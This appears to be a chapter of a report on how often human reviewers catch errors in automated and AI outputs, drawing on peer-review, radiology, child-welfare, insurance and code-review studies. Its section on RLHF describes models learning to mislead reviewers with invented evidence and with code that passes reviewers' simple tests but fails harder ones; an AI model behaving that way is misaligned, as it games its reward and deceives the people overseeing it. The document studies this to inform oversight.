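A reviewer can sometimes tell from a report alone that its results are uncertain, or that nobody has checked how uncertain they are. Nine of the 12 civil-war papers compared models without significance tests or estimates of uncertainty, an omission any trained reader could notice. One paper tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

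### How many errors inspectors find

Reviewers can find faulty joins and leakage by reading code, so it matters how well people read it. Software companies have studied this since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan introduced code inspection. The programmer explains the code to a small team, whose members study it separately and then meet to combine their findings. Companies have recorded the results of tens of thousands of inspections. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that a team typically finds 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of code, and estimates that one person working alone would find 20% to 40%.

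Spreadsheets are a useful comparison because many offices process data in them, and their formulas are a simple form of code. In an experiment Raymond Panko published in 1999, students working individually found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet. It contained only about 20 different formulas, but *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) notes that the students needed about 45 minutes to inspect it. Teams can find up to 80%, and according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), nearly all of the improvement over individuals comes from the errors that individuals have most trouble seeing.

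*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 study in which people found 56% of errors on average. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

These sources differ on how well individuals detect errors. *Thinking is Bad* gives 50% to 60% for both software and spreadsheets, well above the 2016 estimate for code. The experimental spreadsheets were small, and people may do worse on large commercial programs. *Thinking is Bad* recommends inspecting no more than about 200 lines of code in a session of about two hours, because people find fewer errors when they go faster. At that pace, a team of four would need 200 person-hours to inspect a 5,000-line pipeline. That is a lot of time, but far less than the 8,300 hours it would take to read all the benefits office's claims.

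*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites research showing that people have difficulty noticing omissions. Leakage is often an omission, as when the code lacks an instruction to keep each patient's recordings together. An inspector who checks only whether the existing lines are correct may not notice that one is missing.

*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) found that two programs that mark suspicious cells did very poorly compared with people at finding errors in 44 spreadsheets. Results in this area conflict, however, and the paper criticises earlier researchers for planting errors carelessly in their test spreadsheets. These experiments all predate today's AI code checkers.

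A reviewer can trace ordinary processing from data to output by reading the code. People who do this find many errors that no output would reveal, although even a good team can miss one in five. An investigator who receives only the finished flag cannot find errors this way.

### Where opacity comes from

A reviewer who reads the whole pipeline will reach a line that sends each claim to the fitted model and receives a score. That line is easy to understand, but the numbers inside the model are harder to understand because an algorithm, not a programmer, determined them.

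In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which they work.

If a private company had supplied the benefits office's model and refused to show how it worked, the problem would be secrecy, and a contract or court order could require disclosure. If the investigators had full access but could not read code, the office could train them or hire someone who can. Neither remedy removes the opacity that comes from machine learning itself, which affects even an expert with full access.

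How serious the opacity is depends on the model. A logistic regression might add a weight for a mismatch in wages and a smaller one for a recent change of address, so a reviewer could list the factors that contributed most to a score. A random forest, one of the complex models from the civil-war papers, combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the record. A reviewer could follow one tree, but the score depends on all of them.

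Large language models are among the most opaque models. To produce one word or word fragment, a model with 13 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter. A person doing one multiplication per second would need about 1,800 working years to repeat the calculation. They would get the same result as the computer, but still couldn't explain it in terms of wages or addresses.

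Apart from the problem of scale, a model may sort people by combinations of features that nobody has a name for. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, the writer and former Google engineer David Auerbach contrasts categories such as "young women who travel to Greece" with groups that a computer forms by itself, which may mean nothing to a human. He also argues that such models are hard to validate from outside because of the large amount of data and processing that makes them successful.

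Developers can sometimes avoid this kind of opacity with little loss of performance. In the civil-war studies, the complex models had no substantial advantage over logistic regression once the errors were corrected, and Kapoor and Narayanan point to similar results for predicting children's life outcomes and repeat offending. An office that wants to predict fraud should at least compare a simple model with a complex one before accepting a system that its reviewers cannot follow. For other tasks, such as recognising images or producing text, simple models are not a realistic alternative.

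### Judging a system without tracing each calculation

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that critics who call a system a black box should examine the decisions people made in building and adopting it. Someone built the system for a purpose, chose a method and decided that the result was good enough to use. A reviewer can demand the evidence for each of these decisions without tracing the system's calculations.

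Part of that evidence comes from the design process. Kroll would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered, why they rejected them, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. In aviation and other fields where failures can kill people, developers write an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Kroll considers it malpractice to build a system whose results nobody can reproduce when reproducibility matters, as it does in government decisions.

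The rest comes from measuring what the system does. Kroll's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates by race and the designers' requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. The design and the data explain the disparity, so nobody had to trace how the program calculated any particular score.

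This reply is strong when the task is to audit performance, which does not require understanding the model. The design records that Kroll demands would also help with processing errors, since they should include the matching rule, how the developers split their data and the analyses they discarded. Reviewers need these records because test results alone can mislead. All four civil-war papers reported test results, but leakage had made those results worthless as evidence for complex models.

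Kroll's argument that opacity from complexity is a choice is less convincing. He points out that complex aircraft systems still come with robust guarantees of safety, but their designers can state exactly what should happen when a pilot moves a control. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which claims are fraudulent; if they could, the office would not need a model that learns from past cases. Developers can test such a model on examples, but the examples may not cover the next claimant. Kroll himself calls the question of how to test the inner workings of machine-learning systems "far from settled".

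His reply also does not explain why a system produced a particular output. He accepts that even a well-designed system will sometimes be wrong, and he does not think policy should require an explanation for everything a system does. He notes that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either, and that an explanation can sound plausible when the output is wrong. For individuals, he points to laws that let them see and correct the data a system holds about them.

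That would be enough for Maria Lopez, who could prove that the wages were not hers without knowing how the model weighed them. It would not help a claimant whose records are all correct and who was flagged only because her circumstances resemble those in past fraud cases. She has nothing to correct, and an audit of the office's flags would not settle her case. The office also cannot say for certain what caused her flag, although explanation tools are designed to identify the cause. The EU's Court of Justice raised the same difficulty in a case about software that screens air passengers. An investigator can still settle her case by finding out whether she committed fraud, if this can be done without relying on the model.

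## Which errors are obvious to a reviewer and which are not

The critics conclude that reviewers catch only obvious failures. If "obvious" just means "the kind that reviewers catch", the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires rating how obvious each error is before any reviewer has seen it, for example by what a competent reviewer would have to do to notice it.

| What the reviewer has to do | Example of an error |
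|---|---|
| Read the output | A flag gives the claimant's year of birth as 1884 |
| Look up one fact | A report cites an article that does not exist |
| Redo the work | A program gives correct answers for small numbers and wrong ones for large numbers |
| Compare many outputs | A model flags people from one district far more often than their conduct warrants |
| Wait for the outcome | A model predicts in January that a claimant will have a job by June, and she does not |

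Only the errors in the top row are obvious, so if the critics are right, reviewers should catch almost none of the others.

Many systems give a probability instead of a definite prediction, which makes the bottom row harder to apply. If a model puts a claimant's chance of finding a job at 80% and she doesn't find one, the estimate may still be right, because about one in five such claimants would be expected not to find a job. To show that 80% was too high, a reviewer has to wait for the outcomes of many claimants given that estimate and compare the share who found jobs with 80%.

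The same error can be obvious to one reviewer and not to another, depending on which records they see. An investigator who sees only Maria Lopez's joined record has to call the employer to find the mistake, but one who has both original entries can find it by reading them.

Whether an error is obvious also depends on what the reviewer knows. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a teaching video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator says that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of the division, but they copy it before the division starts. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated the video, and all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A biologist would probably have noticed the error while listening, but reviewers without that knowledge would have needed to check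 a textbook.

### When something is missing

Omissions are hard to classify as obvious or not, because everything in the output may be correct. Suppose the report of a medical trial never says whether the doctors who enrolled patients could foresee which treatment the next patient would get. If they could, they might have steered healthier patients towards the new drug. Reviewers can spot this omission from the text alone if they know that a trial report should cover the point, but without that knowledge even careful reading won't reveal it.

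Some omissions, such as an analyst's discarded tests or the fraudulent claims that the benefits office's model failed to flag, leave no trace even for a reviewer who knows what to expect. To find those claims, someone has to reassess a sample of the unflagged ones. The grading can therefore include omissions, but where they rank depends heavily on what the reviewer expects to find.

Reviewers often miss even omissions that a trained reader could see in the text. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* reports that, in 10% of manuscripts, peer review added information about the doctors' ability to foresee treatments. That figure is hard to interpret alone,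 because some of the other manuscripts may already have included this information.

The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) warns of a similar problem with code in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. He cites research showing that people who use automated advice are less likely to notice problems the automation failed to address. In AI-written code, such a problem could be a missing test or instruction for handling some event.

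### Planted flaws in journal papers

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to measure how many their reviewers catch. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to this rate.

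Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% of them.

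These rates are low given that the researchers had written the errors into the text, and a trained reader could recognise at least some of them without any other source. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, an unfair method of assigning patients to treatments, which can invalidate a whole trial. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

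The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. But this can't explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported even fewer errors. The published figures cover only the planted errors that reviewers found, not the sound passages they wrongly criticised, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

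Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch about 66% of errors. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same flaws, such as biased randomisation.

Some of the BMJ reviewers attended a training session or worked through a self-taught course between papers, but this only slightly affected how many errors they found. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) combined four trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely between trials. Adding a reviewer who specialised in statistics did help. This fits the meiosis example, where a specialist could have seen directly what other experts would have had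 to look up.

### How the size of an error affects detection

Dong and colleagues tested whether reviewers catch large errors more often than small ones, using an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on aspects such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan first scored 12 videos on ten aspects without seeing the system's scores. They then saw its score and reasons for each aspect, rated how much they agreed with it, and could change their own scores.

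The researchers replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They counted a planted error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the wrong score at 1 or 2 out of 5.

| Planted errors | Share that experts caught |
|---|---|
| Two points from the original score | 29% |
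| Three points | 41% |
| Four points | 55% |
| All 26 planted errors | 44% |

Experts wrongly objected to 10% of the 80 scores that were close to correct. They were therefore much better than chance at telling right scores from wrong ones, and the size of the error clearly affected how often they objected. But they failed to object to 45% of four-point errors, where something that deserved the lowest mark on the five-point scale got the highest, or the reverse.

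The experts had already watched each video and scored it themselves, so they could check every score the system gave against their own. The researchers also made the test easier by dropping eight of the original 34 planted errors, either because the experts did not clearly agree on the right score or because recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video.

The study's results are also harder to interpret because judging teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion. The experts' own first scores agreed only moderately, so some experts may have truly agreed with a planted score. One researcher decided which scores were correct after seeing the system's comments, but other ways of setting the correct scores gave similar detection rates. The figures are still rough because the study used only 12 videos and 26 planted errors.

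If a reviewer in the benefits office had a 44% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate and checked 2,000 flags, 400 of them wrong, they would catch 176 errors and reject 160 correct flags. The share of wrong flags would fall only from 20% to about 13%, and almost half of the rejections would be mistakes.

Experts who failed to object to a wrong system score did little harm in the experiment, because their own scores stood unless they changed them. Where the system's score was a planted error, they revised 21% of their scores, and only 17% of those revisions, or about 11 of 312 scores, moved towards the error. In the benefits office, by contrast, a wrong flag takes effect if the reviewer does nothing.

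### Models that learn to look right

Training a system to please its reviewers can also change which errors they notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, build a program that predicts those ratings, and train the model to score well on it. This rewards correct answers only as far as the raters can recognise them.

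In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects reviewers. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

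The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with people's ratings of answers in this task and one with general ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. They compared reviewers' judgements of each version before and after RLHF. The detection rates below are for questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of ratings | Detection rate before RLHF | Detection rate after RLHF |
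|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from this task | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

The share of answers that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the models were correct only slightly more often. For the model trained on ratings from the question task, reviewers' judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

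Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, which a reviewer could see from the answer alone. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and reviewers found the invented evidence in them more convincing. To catch these errors, a reviewer had to check the passage. Reading an average passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, and reviewers had about three. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit.

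The programs changed in a similar way. In a pilot study, the students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed the students' own tests but failed harder ones. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

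When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, the models misled reviewers far less often, which suggests that the flawed ratings caused the problem rather than further training itself. The experiment covered only two tasks, with short time limits and models that are small by current standards, so the exact drop in detection may not apply elsewhere. Spinellis argues that current AI programming tools create the same difficulty, because a language model produces likely-looking text, so its faulty code looks plausible. He bases this on psychology and on how the models work, and does not measure how many faults reviewers miss.

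### Citations that do not exist

A reviewer can usually find out within a minute whether a cited article exists by searching for its title. Invented citations still appear in published papers, so reviewers don't catch every error that a single search would expose.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found 295 papers that cited at least one work that does not exist, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Of these, 154 came from the most recent conference, where they made up 3.7% of all papers.

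Invented references continued to appear in publications in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted them in computing education research and found that the number at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found invented citations in at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference whose authors and reviewers are experts in the systems that produce such citations.

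These counts are minimums. Sakai and colleagues, for example, checked only references that mentioned certain conferences or archives. The counts also do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations reviewers caught before publication. But they show that expert reviewers miss many errors that a single search could have exposed.

Reviewers miss invented references partly because they don't know which ones to look up. A typical paper in Sakai's collection has 39 references. If one is invented and a reviewer checks five at random, the chance of finding it is about 13%. Checking all 39 would take 39 minutes at one minute each, and most papers would have no invented references. About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two references that the researchers' software flagged as suspicious. Sakai and colleagues think that only readers who know the cited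 research well are likely to notice an invented reference without searching.

The researchers extracted about 740,000 references. Looking them all up by hand would have taken about six working years at one minute each, so they had a program compare the titles with databases of published work. The program narrowed the list to 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers, and people then confirmed that 295 of those papers had an invented reference. The program had flagged the other 90% for reasons such as errors in reading the PDF. An invented reference does not prove that an author used AI carelessly, since authors can copy one from another source.

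Invented citations have also appeared in court filings, where opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers had looked for the decisions and couldn't find them.

### Call screeners who corrected a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reviewers did better with errors that were harder to see. Call screeners there decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a program has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child on the case will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. A screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation when the predicted risk of removal is in the highest range.

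The county later discovered that the program had calculated some scores wrongly because some of its database queries had returned zeros for information that was on file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those that screeners had seen up to the end of 2017. Most of the errors were small, but some scores were more than 12 points too low.

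Screeners treated wrong scores differently from right ones, even though a score of 13 looks the same either way. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they called for an investigation almost 60% of the time, compared with around 30% for other cases with scores in that range. For cases that should have had the highest predicted risk of removal, the investigation rate stayed about the same however low the displayed score was.

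Besides the score, the screeners had heard the call and could open the county's records on the family, which included past contact with child welfare services and criminal history. These records were correct even when the program wrongly read them as zero. The screeners had also learned to make decisions from this material before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this experience important and question whether newer staff, who had always worked with the score, would do as well.

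The screeners may not have noticed that a score was wrong. The program did not display the information behind the score, so they could not see the false zeros. A screener who judged each case from the call and the records would often have reached a decision closer to the correct score than to the faulty one. Screeners could correct individual outputs this way without finding the fault in the pipeline.

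Screeners were less successful when scores were too high, an error that harms the person wrongly flagged. They declined 34% of all cases that the program marked for mandatory investigation and 43% of those it marked by mistake, so more than half of the wrongly marked families still faced an investigation. For scores below the top range, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparably clear correction of overestimates.

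The study has other limits. The researchers studied past decisions, so they could not vary the screeners' information to see what helped. They also judged most decisions against the score that the program should have shown, which is itself only a prediction. But the results of investigations support their conclusion. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. There are no such results for the calls that screeners decided not to investigate.

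Whether a reviewer catches an error therefore depends only partly on how glaring it is. Experts accepted nearly half of the most extreme wrong scores for teaching videos, while call screeners often corrected scores that didn't look wrong. The screeners could check scores independently against the call and the family's records, which they already consulted as part of their work. Conference reviewers can also check every reference independently, but many evidently don't. Reviewers who could check an output but don't may be short of time, have stopped expecting errors, or show automation bias.

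## How rare errors, time pressure and trust in automation affect reviewers

People tend to give up a search sooner when its target is rare, so they miss a larger share of the targets that are there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They asked participants whether cluttered pictures, made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, contained a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a picture had no tool in it when tools were rare.

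Researchers explain these misses by a "quitting threshold", which is how much a person searches before giving up. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, rare targets lower this threshold, so people leave more of the picture unexamined, and most of their misses come from incomplete searches. People also seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. In signal detection terms, part of the change is therefore a shift in response bias. Haste may add to the misses, since people in laboratory searches can catch some of their own mistakes when they are able to correct their last answer.

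Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in professionals at work. Over nine months, they inserted 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, and missed a much smaller share. Some of that difference may have arisen because radiologists in a special session know they are being tested.

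Reviewers don't always miss rare targets more often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the task was easy and people made few mistakes overall. Rarity may therefore matter less for errors that are easy to see.

One type of target can also be rare even when targets as a whole are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers behave the same way, frequent errors of one kind will not keep them alert to rarer kinds. An investigator who corrects mistaken identities every day could still overlook a database fault that affects one claim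 in a thousand.

Reading a claimant's file is different from searching a picture, so these experiments do not give a detection rate for the benefits office. But an investigator also has to decide when to stop checking a file that looks normal, and a long run of correct flags gives them a reason to stop early.

### The same reviewer with rare and common errors

Rare errors would be a problem even for a reviewer whose attention never faded. Applying the teaching-video experiment's 44% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate to 1,000 outputs illustrates this.

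| | 1% of outputs are wrong | 20% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 200 |
| Errors caught | About 4 | 88 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 99 | 80 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 4% | 52% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are still wrong | 0.6% | 13% |

When 1% of outputs are wrong, about 24 of every 25 rejections are mistakes. If rejections are final, the review then does more good than harm only when letting an error through is at least 22 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output. When 20% of outputs are wrong, the review is worthwhile even if the two mistakes are about equally harmful.

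Rejections look more useful if they only send outputs to someone else for a thorough check. With 1% of outputs wrong, that person would check 103 outputs instead of 1,000 and would find four of the ten errors. A random selection of 103 outputs would contain about one error.

Reviewers who learn how these checks turn out will find that their objections are nearly always wrong. They may reasonably respond by objecting less often, but they will then catch fewer errors.

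The figures for rare errors probably overstate how many the reviewer would catch, because they assume that the detection rate stays at 44%. In the experiment that produced this rate, the experts saw errors regularly, since about a quarter of the scores were planted errors. In the search for tools, the detection rate fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, when tools became rare. The same proportional fall would reduce 44% to 33%, and the reviewer would catch about three of the ten errors. False alarms would probably fall too, but if they halved, there would still be about 15 for every error caught.

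An office that improves its model until only 1% of flags are wrong should therefore expect its reviewers to remove four errors per 1,000 flags instead of 88. Claimants would still be much safer, because fewer than 1% of the flags that pass review would be wrong, compared with 13% under the old model. Nearly all of that improvement would come from the model. A low detection rate is most worrying where people rely on review to catch the errors of a system that is often wrong.

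### Seconds per case

Making people take longer does not necessarily reduce the rarity effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to reduce it, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Reviewers still need enough time to open a file, however, and some organisations allow less than that.

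In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna refused payment for certain medical tests. Cigna's software compared the code for each test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor to be denied. A former Cigna doctor said of signing off the denials in batches, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

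At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Even with 40 eight-hour days spent on nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna (2023) disputes this account in a press release, calling it a misrepresentation of a process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a longer reply, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and treatments, takes place after the patient has received care, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. According to the company, the software only matches codes and uses no artificial intelligence, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match,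 but a former executive who helped design the process told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

The reply does not explain how a doctor could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. In that time, a reviewer might notice something odd in a list of claims but could not read a patient's history. Still, we cannot tell from the speed how many of the denials were wrong. The software may have applied the company's list correctly almost every time, leaving little to correct for a doctor who checked only the codes. To judge whether the patient needed the test, the doctor would have had to read the patient's file.

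One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor's review also failed, so lack of time was not the only obstacle. Appeals like this one cannot provide an error rate for all the denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

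Another Cigna doctor, Day, described a different process, in which nurses prepared cases for doctors to decide. PNHP, a doctors' organisation that campaigns for public health insurance, republished her account. Day read medical records and looked up guidelines before deciding, and she found errors in the nurses' files that could have led to wrongful denials. She also cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues, some of whom, she said, pasted in the nurse's wording and moved on. Her account comes from one person and includes no count of errors, but it describes errors that a doctor could find only by reading the file.

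### When output grows faster than the number of reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements of what happens when reviewers have more to check. It studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity within a year by using AI tools. The measure was the number of completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other developers can examine before the changes take effect.

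By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total had roughly tripled, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
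| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people did about as much detailed reviewing as before and checked the extra pull requests less closely. However, a reviewer who approved without comment may have read the code and found nothing to criticise.

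Reviewers do not seem to have treated AI-written code as especially trustworthy. He et al. compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as the others, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. The growing workload and the company's decision to route some changes through automatic approval better explain the drop in human review.

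Reviewers at other organisations show a similar strain, though they do treat AI-written code differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including many AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes.

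*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little prior involvement in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The researchers suggest that these may have been easy tasks. When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

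### What the steady revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, such as a faulty one, did not become a larger share of all pull requests after human review decreased. Their share may have declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. If human review had been stopping many serious faults, one might expect more faults to get through once there was less of it.

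Like He and colleagues, we read this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence that human review had been useless. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and that reviewers catch 40% of the faults in the changes they examine. They would stop about 18 faults if they reviewed 89% of changes, and about 14 if they reviewed 68%. About four more faults per 1,000 changes would get through, and the automated reviewers might catch some of those.

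A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and undo the change instead of repairing it. Faults that make a program harder to maintain, or that cause harm only in unusual circumstances, may not lead to a revert for years, if ever. With fewer people reading the code closely, developers might even notice fewer of its faults.

Growth in the total number of pull requests also complicates the measure. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with AI use, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so the share of reverts fell although their number grew. The company's figures would look much the same if automated reviewers had successfully replaced people, if people had caught few serious faults to begin with, or if the faults had not yet come to light. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to thoroughly examine a sample of the accepted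 changes and count the faults.

### Justified trust and automation bias

A reviewer with enough time can still give too much weight to a system's answer, though agreeing with the system is often sensible. Suppose the benefits office's model is right about 95% of claims, an investigator working only from the file is right about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree about whether a claim is fraudulent, the model is right 83% of the time, so an investigator who cannot check further should usually accept its answer.

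Such trust is justified, but an investigator who always defers to the model detects none of its errors, and the office would get the same decisions without the review. For the review to add anything, the investigator has to recognise at least some of the cases in which the model is wrong.

Automation bias occurs when reviewers trust a system more than the evidence justifies. They may accept an output despite contrary information in front of them, or skip an easy check because a machine has already given an answer. Researchers can measure this bias by having reviewers judge the same cases with and without the system's output, or by telling some reviewers that an answer came from a machine and others that the same answer came from a person.

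*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on a standard scale for suspected breast cancer after seeing a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

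| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help radiologists got from right ones. Still, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

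Ten correct suggestions were also too few to justify so much trust. By the sampling formula used earlier for defective records, ten correct answers in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 26%. But the radiologists had other reasons to expect a good system, since a hospital would not normally buy one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. Some of the AI findings marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false findings as unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very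 experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the most experienced readers showed no sign of deference to the AI on this measure.

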